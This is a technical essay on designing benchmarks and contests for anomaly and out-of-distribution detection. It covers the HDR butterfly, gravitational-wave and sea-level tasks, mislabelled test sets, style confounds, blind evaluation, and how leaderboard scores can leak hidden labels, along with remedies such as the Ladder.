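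Open-set recognition usually takes its anomalies from held-out classes, which reduces the problem of differing collections. All the pictures come from one dataset, so a detector has to rely on their content. However, splitting a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10 into six known classes and four unknown ones makes a very small test. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by pairing related datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have different classes but both came from a larger collection called Tiny Images. With a pretrained network, the builder also has to check that pretraining didn't include the held-out classes.

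A builder can also generate anomalies. Mukhoti and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. They added two terms to the generator's training. The first measures how different a generated image looks from the training photographs. The second measures how much a group of classifiers disagree about it:

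disagreement = H(average of the classifiers' probabilities) − average of H(each classifier's probabilities).

H is the entropy, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose there are two classifiers and two classes, cat and dog. If one classifier gives 100% to cat and the other gives 100% to dog, their average is 50% each and the disagreement is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. If both classifiers give 50% to each class, the disagreement is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0, because their predictions are the same.

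Mukhoti and colleagues made near OOD images by training the generator to keep the visual difference small and the disagreement large. For covariate shifts, they trained a related network to alter real photographs so that the visual difference was large and the disagreement small. Leading detectors did worse on the generated images than on the standard tests, but models that did well on one also tended to do well on the other. They suggest that researchers may not need a separate set of anomalies.

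That conclusion assumes that the standard tests are a good guide to real use, as the paper acknowledges. The method also tends to miss the errors that a safety test most needs to include. If every classifier confidently gives an unfamiliar image the same wrong label, their disagreement is close to 0, so training steers the generator away from such images.

Simulation suits fields with good theories of what an anomaly would look like. The builder knows exactly which inputs contain a simulated event, can make the event as faint as necessary, and can include events that nobody has yet observed. Adding simulated events to real recordings keeps the background realistic. However, a simulation can include only what somebody could describe, and a detector may learn to recognise flaws in the simulation.

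The remaining source is real cases that the organisers identify using evidence the detector never receives. For example, a DNA test may show that a butterfly in a photograph is a hybrid. The labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of the photograph. But such cases are scarce and expensive, and the sample reflects what people happened to collect.

Another problem is that a photograph may not show whether an animal is a hybrid. In *Anomaly Detection*, a set of slides for contest participants, Campolongo explains that dominant genes can make a hybrid look like one of its parents. No detector could recognise such a hybrid from its wings, so the best achievable score is unknown and may be well below perfect.

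Testing inputs as a group can reveal a pattern that is too faint to be conclusive in any one of them. *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) compares a batch of 100 butterfly images with a reference sample of 1,000 to determine whether the batch contains hybrids, which the researchers added at 5% to 20% of the background. Even batch testing would miss hybrids that look exactly like a parent.

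### Leaving the type out of the answer key

Suppose a factory wants to test detectors on scratched, dented and misprinted parts. If it publishes labelled examples of each fault, developers can train an ordinary classifier with one class for normal parts and one for each fault. This classifier might score almost perfectly on the test and still accept a cracked part as normal, because its training data included no cracked parts.

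An organiser can discourage developers from building a classifier for specific faults by leaving the anomaly type out of the answer key. The key marks each hidden input only as normal or anomalous, and the detector must return a single anomaly score. Developers then have no list of named faults to work from, and their detectors get no credit for identifying the type of fault.

If the developers have sample anomalies, they can train a classifier to separate normal data from anomalous data even when the names have been removed. The classifier will learn whatever the samples have in common, so the hidden data also need types of anomaly that appear in none of the samples.

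The organiser can still keep a private record of the anomaly types and use it to analyse the results afterwards. Suppose the hidden anomalies are 90 scratched parts and 10 cracked ones, and a detector has an AUROC of 1 on the scratches and 0.5 on the cracks. Its overall AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With the private record, the organiser can see that the detector does no better than chance on cracks despite this high score. But if the organiser publishes separate scores for each type while the contest is running, developers learn which types to prepare for.

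### The HDR challenge

The US National Science Foundation's Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR) programme ran a contest that used several of these methods. It had three tasks, closed on 31 January 2025 and attracted more than 600 teams. The NSF HDR website told participants that finding anomalies is unusual because "we do not know what exactly to look for". The organisers needed to know in order to mark the answers. *Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (Campolongo, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used evidence and scientific knowledge that the participants didn't have.

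| | Butterflies | Gravitational waves | Sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' data | Photographs | Recordings from two observatories | Satellite maps of the North Atlantic |
| Anomaly | A hybrid of two subspecies | A signal from space | A flood-level day at a coastal station |
| How the organisers knew | DNA | They simulated the signals | Water-level gauges |
| Sample anomalies | One type of hybrid | Merging black holes and generic pulses | Dates of past floods |
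| Share of normal cases to accept | 95% | 90% | 95% |

The organisers planned three sets of data for each task. The public training set had normal cases and sample anomalies, but the samples didn't cover every type in the hidden data. The testing set contained hidden anomalies, and the organisers used it to score entries on a public leaderboard during the contest. They built the final set in the same way and kept it unused until the end so nobody could tune a detector to it.

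The butterfly task used two species that separated about 12 million years ago and have since evolved to look alike. Participants trained their models on 2,001 ordinary butterflies and 91 hybrids from one species, *Heliconius erato*. These hybrids all came from one pair of subspecies. The testing set had about 1,100 images and the final set about 2,200. They included more hybrids from that pair, hybrids from other pairs of *erato* subspecies, and ordinary and hybrid butterflies from the second species, *Heliconius melpomene*.

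The test included unseen pairs because n subspecies can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten subspecies make 45, far more than a typical collection would cover. The test also included ordinary *melpomene* butterflies. Participants had no pictures of that species, but the answer key counted its ordinary members as normal, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would do badly.

Imageomics' *Harnessing the Data Revolution (HDR) Anomaly ML Challenge*, the organisers' guide to the task, adds that the hybrid in the training data was the most numerous only because of how people had collected the specimens. It may not be the most common in nature.

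The gravitational-wave task used recordings from the two LIGO observatories in the United States, which measure tiny distortions of space. A real signal reaches both observatories at almost the same time and has a similar shape in each, while a local disturbance such as an earthquake can produce a large "glitch" at one of them. Although glitches are unusual, the organisers decided that an anomaly detector should not flag them, and removed them from the training background.

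Participants received windows of data about 50 milliseconds long from both observatories. Some contained only background noise. In others, the organisers had added simulated black-hole mergers or sine-Gaussian pulses, which are brief oscillations that swell and fade. The pulses stood in for sources that physicists know little about.

In *Detecting Anomalous Gravitational Wave Signals*, Govorkova, Chou and Harris separate known unknowns, such as collapsing stars whose signals are hard to model, from sources that nobody expects. A simulated test mainly covers the known unknowns. A generic pulse might resemble the signal from an unexpected source, but nobody can check this in advance. The test's background recordings also span only about 71 minutes of one observing run, so they may not represent the noise on other days.

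For the sea-level task, participants received satellite maps and flood dates for 12 stations on the US east coast from 1993 to 2013, and had to identify floods from 2014 to 2023. Cohen (2024) reports in *NSF HDR ML Hackathon 2024* that they submitted a yes or no for each station on each day, almost 44,000 answers in all. The years were new but the type of anomaly was the same as in training, so the task was closer to ordinary prediction than to a test of whether a model can detect something unfamiliar. According to iHARP's *NSF HDR Machine Learning Challenge*, the programme's second contest, in 2025–26, moved openly towards prediction by testing how well models perform beyond the range of their training data.

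Campolongo and colleagues give one scoring rule for all three tasks. The scorer sets a threshold that a fixed share of normal cases pass, then measures the share of anomalies that also pass. For the butterflies this is FPR95. The rule doesn't suit the sea-level task, because the answers are yes or no and a threshold needs a numerical score. The same paper lists other measures for that task, including the average hit rate and false-alarm rate. A builder should check that the planned score can be calculated from answers in the chosen format.

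### What the butterfly results showed

Published results for the butterfly task mostly use the area under the precision-recall curve instead. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches. The area is 1 for a perfect detector and, for one that guesses, roughly equal to the share of anomalies in the data, which can be close to 0.

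The table combines the organisers' two baselines, from Campolongo's slides, with the leading entries listed by Ruan, Fang and colleagues in *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering* (2025). The baselines use BioCLIP, trained on pictures of living things, and DINOv2, a general image network. Ruan and colleagues label the column for unseen pairs "non-hybrid", but they almost certainly mean the hybrids missing from the training data.

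| Detector | *Erato* hybrids, pair seen in training | *Erato* hybrids, unseen pairs | *Melpomene* hybrids | Overall contest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP baseline | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.73 | – |
| DINOv2 baseline | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.75 | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| anomalyfactory | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Tater TOT | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 20iterations | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

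Every detector did very well on the hybrid it had trained on and much worse on hybrids from unseen pairs. Some of this gap is due to the measure, because a rare type of anomaly lowers the area even for a good detector. Without the number of hybrids of each type, it is impossible to tell how far a score of 0.21 is above guessing. Both baselines scored 0.92 on *erato* hybrids as a whole, so finding the weakness required the private type labels.

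The *melpomene* results are better than those for unseen pairs, but they are weak evidence that the detectors can recognise new anomalies. The organisers chose *melpomene* subspecies that mimic the parents of the training hybrid, so their offspring probably resemble that hybrid.

Ruan and colleagues report that they came second in the development phase and first on the final data. Their method shows how much the participants knew about the anomalies. They trained a classifier of subspecies, giving an ordinary butterfly a target of 100% for its own subspecies and a hybrid a target of 50% for each parent. If p₁ and p₂ are the two largest probabilities for a new image, then

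anomaly score = 1 − p₁ if p₁ > 0.75, and p₁ + p₂ otherwise.

The following made-up probabilities show how this rule works.

| Butterfly | p₁ | p₂ | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid halfway between its parents | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Hybrid that looks like one parent | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Insect unlike any known subspecies | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The strange insect gets a much lower score than the typical hybrid. The maximum softmax baseline would reverse that ranking, with 0.85 for the insect and 0.50 for the hybrid. Ruan and colleagues had built a detector of hybrids, which was a sensible way to win because the organisers had told everyone that the anomalies would be hybrids. Participants knew the kind of anomaly but not which pairs to expect, so the hybrids were known unknowns, a term Campolongo and colleagues also use for them.

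The winning team also prepared for the second species by randomly changing the colours of the training images. Without this step, their result on *melpomene* hybrids fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

### Known objects among the unknown ones

A test set is flawed if some of its "anomalies" are normal. Suppose a tenth of them show known classes, and a detector treats these like any other normal input. Each will get a higher anomaly score than a random normal input only half the time. Even a perfect detector would then have an AUROC of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and an FPR95 of 9.5%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images. These images also make it harder to tell a good detector from a mediocre one.

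In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found this problem in the usual benchmark for object detectors, which are models that draw boxes around the things in a picture and name them. The benchmark takes models trained on a few kinds of object, runs them on pictures that are supposed to contain none of those kinds, and counts every box they draw as a mistake that should raise an alarm.

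But many of the pictures did contain known objects. Some showed people, who were sometimes unlabelled. Some showed dining tables, one of the known classes, because the original labellers had marked the spoons, glasses and food but not the table underneath. If a model correctly named a person or a table, the test would mark the answer wrong and count an alarm over it as a success.

Montoya and colleagues also found that some pictures had no effect on the score. The benchmark scores only the boxes a model draws, so a picture in which it draws none contributes nothing. With a standard model, this happened in 27% to 59% of the "unknown" pictures, depending on the datasets. The benchmark therefore doesn't penalise a model for missing a camel on the road entirely, even though that could cause a crash.

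To clean the benchmark, they used the existing labels to remove pictures of known objects automatically, then checked every remaining picture by hand for known objects that the labels had missed. They listed the pictures they kept so that others could rebuild the set. They also added measures such as the share of unknown objects that the system finds. These measures require complete labels for the unknown objects, because finding an unlabelled object counts as an error.

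Class names can mislead in the same way. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give examples from tests that use ImageNet's thousand classes as the normal data. One test counted "pastry dough" as an anomaly although "dough" is a known class. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues' large species collection contained a mushroom from the known class "agaric". Classes with distinct names can also have overlapping pictures. Most photographs of a "basin" could equally be labelled "lakeside", and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing it.

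ImageNet-OOD draws on the larger ImageNet-21K collection but excludes every known class, along with any broader or narrower class in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. Because the hierarchy has gaps (it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore", for example), the dataset also excludes all living things and any other class that might fall within a broad reading of a known one, like the cat in the dog-and-vehicle example.

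Choosing 637 of the remaining classes by hand took 20 hours, and removing mislabelled images took another six, which left 31,807 images. That is modest work for a widely usable test set. But the set has no new animals or plants, so anyone building a wildlife detector needs different anomalies.

The normal data need the same inspection, since ImageNet's own validation set contained the mislabelled photographs that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected.

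### Changes of style mistaken for changes of content

Anomalies from new classes can also differ from the normal data in irrelevant ways, such as picture style. To keep such differences small, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky drew the images in ImageNet-OOD from the same source as the normal photographs. This let them measure how strongly detectors respond to style and to content.

They compared it with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, such as drawings. They used a network trained on a separate collection to measure each picture's distance from the nearest normal photograph, then matched groups of pictures from the two sets by that distance. At equal distances, the energy detector and two other recent detectors were better at flagging known objects in a new style than new objects.

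A more direct test treated ImageNet-R as normal and ImageNet-OOD as the anomalies. All nine detectors scored below 0.5, so they rated a drawing of a familiar object as more anomalous than a photograph of an unfamiliar one more often than not. Maximum softmax probability did best, at 0.480, and energy scored 0.389.

A small change to an image can have a large effect on a detector's score. A detector called ReAct scored one photograph of an ostrich as more normal than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, ReAct scored the photograph as more normal than only 61% of them. The classifier was still 98% confident that it showed an ostrich.

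This sensitivity may have made the field's progress look greater than it was. On OpenImage-O, a set of anomalies from a different source, ASH had an AUROC of 0.901, against 0.846 for the older baseline, maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH scored 0.795 and the baseline 0.798, and no detector beat the baseline by as much as 0.01. The two sets also contain different classes, so style may not explain the whole change. But someone who tested only on OpenImage-O would have concluded that the newer detectors were clearly better at recognising new objects.

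Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also propose a check that takes little work. They ran detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. No image is familiar to such a network, so a detector attached to it should have an AUROC of about 0.5. The detectors did score about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, but they scored above 0.5 on blurred versions of normal photographs and below 0.5 on noisy versions.

Anyone building a new set of anomalies can run the same check on it. If a detector on an untrained network scores clearly above or below 0.5 at separating the anomalies from the normal data, the two sets differ in some simple property such as sharpness. A score near 0.5 is reassuring, but a trained network might still pick up subtler differences.

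### Near, far and full-spectrum sets

Removing differences in style helps to isolate new content, but a deployed model will be given inputs with both kinds of change. Full-spectrum tests include both by keeping the same anomalies and adding changes in style, called covariate shifts, to the normal images. For example, a detector trained on dogs has to accept a blurred photo of a dog and flag a kind of animal it wasn't trained on.

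In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues build the full-spectrum version for ImageNet from ImageNet-R, newly collected photographs of the known classes, and photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. On this version, AUROC on near anomalies fell by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors. For the maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608 on near anomalies and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones.

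Some of those extra alarms might be useful. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 54% on the enlarged set of normal images, so it mislabelled many of the altered photographs. A full-spectrum test still counts an alarm on a mislabelled photograph as false. The test suits a builder who has decided that the classifier should handle these changes and wants to know whether the detector will raise alarms on them.

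OpenOOD v1.5 also reports near and far anomalies separately, since good results on the easier far ones could otherwise hide poor results on the harder near ones. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted the anomaly sets by content, with photographs of other objects as near anomalies and digits, textures and scenes as far ones. They removed about 2,500 images that overlapped with the known classes.

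ImageNet has too many classes to separate near anomalies from far ones by content, so the anomaly sets were grouped by how well existing detectors did on them. This grouping is useful for reporting, but it makes the finding that near anomalies are harder to detect partly circular. A new kind of detector might also do badly on different sets.

Montoya and colleagues show why it is better to define distance separately from difficulty. They sorted their pictures by category and checked the sorting with an image network's measure of similarity. Near anomalies are usually harder to flag in image classification, but in object detection, systems correctly identified about 14% of the unknown objects in the near sets and only 3% to 9% in the most distant ones. A model trained on horses is likely to draw a box around a zebra, which gives the detector a chance to flag it, but the model may ignore a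 completely unfamiliar object.

Zhang and colleagues keep the classes in the sample anomalies used for training and tuning separate from the classes in the test. The previous version of OpenOOD didn't always do this, which turned part of the test into ordinary classification of known classes.

Anomalies used for training or tuning can affect the results if they resemble the test anomalies, even when the two sets share no classes. Outlier exposure had the best result on near anomalies for CIFAR-100, at 0.883, because its training outliers were similar to one of the test sets. On far anomalies it scored 0.814, below several methods that used no outliers. For ImageNet, the tuning samples come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets, though with different classes. A detector's settings can therefore adapt to the way that collection looks. It would be stricter to take the tuning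 samples from a collection not used in the test.

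## Why and how to keep the test blind

Blind evaluation means testing a detector whose developers have not seen the test anomalies or been told their type.

1. Developers who know the test anomalies can tune a detector to them, either deliberately or by keeping whichever version scores best.
2. The score then measures how well the detector recognises those particular anomalies.
3. Anomalies that nobody foresaw will be different.
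4. The score therefore overstates how well the detector will recognise unforeseen anomalies.

The classifier in the earlier factory example could fail this way, scoring almost perfectly on scratches, dents and misprints while accepting a cracked part.

The third step is the weakest, because an unforeseen anomaly may resemble the ones in the test. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2021) reports that when labelled anomalies resembled normal data, training on them improved detection of similar anomalies but could make detection of different ones much worse. Training on labelled anomalies was more useful when they looked unlike normal data. A developer who tunes a detector on familiar anomalies can therefore make it worse at detecting others, and a test on the familiar ones would show only the improvement.

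Blindness also makes a contest fairer. If some teams know the anomalies and others have to guess, the ranking partly reflects who had better information. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE, a contest in which teams had to recognise AI-generated videos without seeing any of the contest's data. The organisers ran every entry on the same type of computer with the same time limit. This gave the teams equal conditions during the test, though some may still have had more training data or money beforehand.

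### OD-test and its third dataset

The best-known experiment on this problem is OD-test, which Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, designed as a stricter version of the usual test. Researchers had mostly used two datasets, one normal and one anomalous, and had tuned detectors on samples from both. OD-test uses three:

- a source dataset, which counts as normal
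- a set of tuning outliers, which the developer may use to choose the detector's settings
- a set of unseen outliers, which supplies the anomalies for the test.

The procedure is as follows.

1. Train the detector on the source dataset, leaving settings such as the threshold open.
2. Choose the settings that best separate normal images from the tuning outliers.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy at separating new normal images from the unseen outliers.
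4. Repeat this for every suitable combination of datasets and average the results.

Normal images and outliers have equal weight, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

Suppose a classifier gives normal photographs a maximum softmax probability of at least 0.9 and gives random noise at most 0.3. A detector with a threshold of 0.6 separates the two perfectly. If the unseen outliers are drawings that the classifier gives 0.8, the detector accepts them all as normal, although a threshold of 0.85 would have caught them.

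Shafaei and colleagues used six image datasets as normal data, and took outliers from these six, a seventh dataset and two kinds of random noise. This gave 46 pairs for the usual test and 308 triplets for OD-test. They also tested an ordinary binary classifier trained to separate the normal images from the tuning outliers. It was almost perfect on the two datasets it had trained with, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. If it still accepted nearly all the normal images, it must have caught only about 36% of the new outliers, since the average of 100% and 36% is 68%.

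The best method was ODIN, which alters each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence and then applies a threshold to a rescaled softmax probability. Its average accuracy was still below 80%. In general, the usual test overestimated methods more when they had more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers.

Shafaei and colleagues call the outliers in the third dataset "unknown unknowns". They had not tuned the detectors on these outliers, but they had chosen every dataset themselves from well-known public collections. OD-test therefore measures how detectors perform when the test outliers differ from the tuning outliers, but not how well they handle anomalies that their developers failed to anticipate.

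### Later work on the same problem

Because OD-test measures accuracy at a single threshold, some of the fall could come from a badly placed threshold. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) repeated the experiment with AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The results for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector still varied widely with the choice of tuning outliers. Handwritten digits and letters were the best choice for detecting pictures of clothes, while photographs of scenes or even random noise were better for detecting photographs of new objects. The paper's own detector, which has no settings to tune on sample outliers, gave steadier results.

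*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer detectors, and the choice of tuning outliers could even change which detector ranked first. The paper also proposes a way to tune without outside anomalies. The developer trains several networks, each without a few of the normal classes, and chooses the settings that best detect the missing classes on average. The developer then applies these settings to the original network, which was trained on all the classes.

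The table gives AUROC for detectors tuned on random noise and on held-out classes, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. ReAct, VRA and PLF all reshape a network's internal activations before computing a score.

| Detector | Number of settings | Tuned on noise | Tuned on held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| ReAct | 1 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
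| ASH | 1 | 0.742 | 0.768 |
| VRA | 3 | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| PLF | 7 | 0.825 | 0.856 |

The two detectors with several settings suffered most from tuning on noise, which fits OD-test's finding about freedom to adapt. In most comparisons, tuning on held-out classes worked about as well as tuning on OpenOOD's chosen outliers. The largest losses were on far anomalies, where PLF's AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 0.919 with held-out classes and 0.953 with OpenOOD's outliers. Tuning on held-out classes takes more computing (the CIFAR-10 experiment alone needed 50 extra networks), but it removes one reason to give developers sample anomalies.

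Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on obvious anomalies in tables of data, then replaced more and more of the test anomalies with subtler, unfamiliar types. Specialised anomaly detectors did best when all the types were familiar, but their results fell sharply as the share of unfamiliar types rose. General-purpose models pretrained on many tables declined less and overtook them. A test with only familiar anomalies would therefore have favoured the models that handle unfamiliar ones worse.

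### Degrees of blindness

Tests differ in how much they withhold from developers. The table lists five common arrangements, from the least blind to the most.

| Arrangement | Test inputs | Which inputs are anomalies | Type of anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning on the test anomalies | Known | Known | Known |
| Tuning on other anomalies | Public, but set aside | Public, but set aside | Known |
| Labels withheld | Known | Hidden | Usually known |
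| Inputs withheld | Hidden | Hidden | Usually known |
| Type withheld | Known or hidden | Hidden | Hidden, sometimes with whether any exist |

Researchers still sometimes tune detectors on the anomalies used to test them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested detectors on images with artefacts such as ink marks. For each type of artefact, it reported the settings that gave the best average score on that artefact, on the grounds that a fair comparison needs a thorough search of each method's settings. Such a search shows what a method could achieve with ideal settings, but nobody can find those settings for an anomaly that has not yet appeared. It also favours methods with more settings to search.

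Developers can tune to a test in less obvious ways, such as by using it to choose when to stop training. Yao and colleagues report that most earlier papers on detecting anomalies in video gave the result from whichever training round did best on the test set. When Yao and colleagues used the last round for all seven methods they compared, one of the oldest came first and a newer, more complex one came last. They attribute this partly to the change in procedure.

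OpenOOD tunes methods on outliers whose classes do not appear in the test. But the test sets are public, so a researcher can tune ten designs correctly, look at their test results and publish the best one. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also warns that default settings usually come from tuning on networks trained in the standard way, which can bias a comparison with other networks.

**Labels withheld.** Participants receive the test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalies, and send back their answers. They can still look at the inputs, so if 50 pictures show cracked parts, a participant can mark them by hand or adjust the detector until it flags them. The organisers of TrojAI, a US programme on detecting harmful behaviour planted in AI models, rejected this arrangement because giving teams the test data would allow much more manual intervention, possibly including people solving the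 problems themselves (*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026).

**Inputs withheld.** Participants submit a detector, and the organisers run it on data the participants never receive. The SAFE organisers cut each detector off from the internet before loading the videos, so it couldn't send the videos out or call an outside service. Information can still leak through scores and error messages. For instance, a detector could write a description of each input into its error log, which participants would see if the organisers returned the log unfiltered.

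Participants also usually know what they are looking for. SAFE's teams knew that the anomalies were AI-generated videos, but not which generators the organisers had used. Teams in the HDR butterfly task likewise knew to look for hybrids.

**Type withheld.** *New Methods and Datasets for Group Anomaly Detection From Fundamental Physics* (2021) describes a particle physics contest in which participants received a practice dataset with a labelled signal and three "black boxes" about which they were told nothing. For each box, they had to give a p-value for the hypothesis that it contained no new particles (the probability of seeing data at least as unusual as these if the hypothesis were true), describe any new particles and estimate the number of signal events. A team could therefore be wrong by reporting new particles in a box that had none, an error that is impossible if everyone knows that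 anomalies are present.

Even in this contest, the practice signal gave participants some idea of what to expect, and they could examine the boxes as closely as they liked. The boxes could also serve as a blind test only once, because the organisers published the labels afterwards.

To get evidence about unknown unknowns, the organisers should withhold both the test inputs and their type from the developers. If the developers know the type, a good score is evidence only about known unknowns, even if the organisers keep the inputs secret.

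### How scores reveal a hidden test

Each score the organisers return reveals a little about the hidden labels. The simplest way to exploit this is to change one answer at a time. Suppose a test has 100 hidden labels and the leaderboard shows accuracy. A participant submits "normal" for every input and then changes the first answer to "anomaly". If the score rises by one point, the first input is an anomaly, and if it falls by one point, the input is normal. Repeating this for the other inputs reveals every label.

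*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a faster method for large tests. The participant submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that get more than half the labels right and combines them by majority vote. In this made-up example, the correct labels are A N A N N, where A means anomaly and N means normal.

| Submission | Answers | Number correct | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A N N N A | 3 | Yes |
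| 2 | N N A N A | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | A A A A N | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | N A N N A | 1 | No |
| 5 | N A A A A | 1 | No |
| Majority of 1, 2 and 3 | A N A N A | 4 | – |

No guess got more than three right, but the vote gets four. The example exaggerates the effect, because with thousands of labels each random guess is only slightly better or worse than half. Even so, small advantages accumulate over many submissions. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n hidden labels, the attack can raise the score above chance by an amount that grows in proportion to

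√(k/n).

Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the false gain. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the final vote should get roughly 61% of the labels right, even though the participant has learned nothing about recognising anomalies.

Withholding the inputs does not prevent this attack, because a submitted program can calculate a random but repeatable answer from each input's pixels. A later program can then choose its answers by a vote among the calculations that scored well.

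An honest team can get a misleading score in a similar way. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a detector on a hidden test with 100 anomalies, and each version would catch half of all anomalies in the long run. Each version's measured rate will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points by chance. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will score about 59%. Versions of one detector usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the best score still tends to be too high.

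In practice the damage may be small. Blum and Hardt examined a Kaggle contest with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. The leading entries did slightly worse on the 3,600 inputs used for the public leaderboard than on the 8,400 kept for the final ranking, the opposite of what overfitting would cause. Blum and Hardt suggest that teams do little harm if they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version is clearly better than their previous best.

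### Limiting the leak

Organisers usually limit the number of submissions. SAFE allowed three a day, and each team in a contest for AI agents that manage industrial equipment had 50 attempts in all. These limits work only if a team can't open more accounts. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* that 52% of the teams in the equipment contest listed more than one username. This makes a limit per account hard to enforce, although listing several members is not cheating.

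Limiting each team's submissions does not stop scores from accumulating over the years. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, cite the ARC Prize, a contest of reasoning puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged a risk of overfitting.

Another remedy is to return less information, for example by rounding scores. Rounding helps only if it hides differences of about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to 0.001 of a percentage point, which was far too fine to stop the attack.

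Their own proposal, the Ladder, shows a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. If the best accuracy so far is 80% and the margin is one point, an entry with 80.5% leaves the leaderboard at 80%, while an entry with 82% raises it to 82%. A participant can then no longer tell which of many small changes helped. The largest possible error of the leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to

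(log k / n)^(1/3).

Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies this quantity by only 1.26, but multiplies √(k/n) by 10. In the Kaggle contest, the Ladder would have produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, so it would have done little harm to honest teams. However, it does not solve the problem of multiple accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a result in which the number of test inputs needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

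The most dependable remedy is a separate final test set on which nobody has received scores. Blum and Hardt simulated their attack using 4,000 labels to compute the leaderboard scores and holding back another 8,000. The final vote did much better than chance on the 4,000 but no better on the 8,000.

A final set should also contain types of anomaly that the leaderboard set lacks. SAFE's leaderboard used videos from six of its 13 generators and 10 of its 21 sources of real video. The final ranking used all of them, including those on which teams had already received scores. Ranking teams only on the generators and sources held back would be stricter. *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023) describes a contest on finding dividing cells in microscope images. The organisers took the preliminary images from four domains that did not appear in the final test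 and allowed one run a day for two weeks.

The final set must also be large enough to give a stable ranking. In the equipment contest, the public and hidden phases had 11 tasks each, so each task was worth nine percentage points. In the part of the contest on carrying out plans, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 among 13 entries. Patel and colleagues conclude that a good public score did not predict a good hidden one. However, the result can't show whether teams had overfitted, because there were so few tasks and entries and the hidden phase included new kinds of equipment.

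### Objections to secrecy

Secrecy makes mistakes in a test harder to find. Techapanurak and colleagues discovered that two widely used sets of anomalies had a two-pixel-wide black frame around every image. In one comparison, ODIN's AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.885 when they used versions without the frame. They could find this flaw because the images were public. With a hidden set, only the organisers could have noticed it, and every team would have received a misleading score until they did.

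Organisers can answer much of this objection by publishing the data after the contest. Cioppa and colleagues recommend a "sealed exam", an idea they take from Cruz and Aji. Teams submit their final systems before the organisers reveal the test, an independent party runs them all the same way, and the organisers then release the tasks and the scoring code. Outsiders can then check everything, but the organisers need new anomalies for the next contest. Cioppa and colleagues accept permanent secrecy when a government agency is choosing a supplier, because a trustworthy score matters more there than letting other researchers repeat the test.

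Organisers can keep the anomalies secret and still publish how they calculate the scores. In the equipment contest, the final score combined two results on a scale of 0 to 100 with a third on a scale of 0 to 1. The third was supposed to count for 10% of the final score but had almost no effect. Patel and colleagues calculated that putting it on the same scale as the others would have swapped the top two teams.

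Developers complain that they can't see why a detector failed. It may have missed the anomalies or crashed on the organisers' computer. In the equipment contest, 53 of 300 submissions failed the platform's technical checks, and each failure used up one of the team's attempts. TrojAI's organisers also found that researchers often write software on the assumption that they will be there to supervise it.

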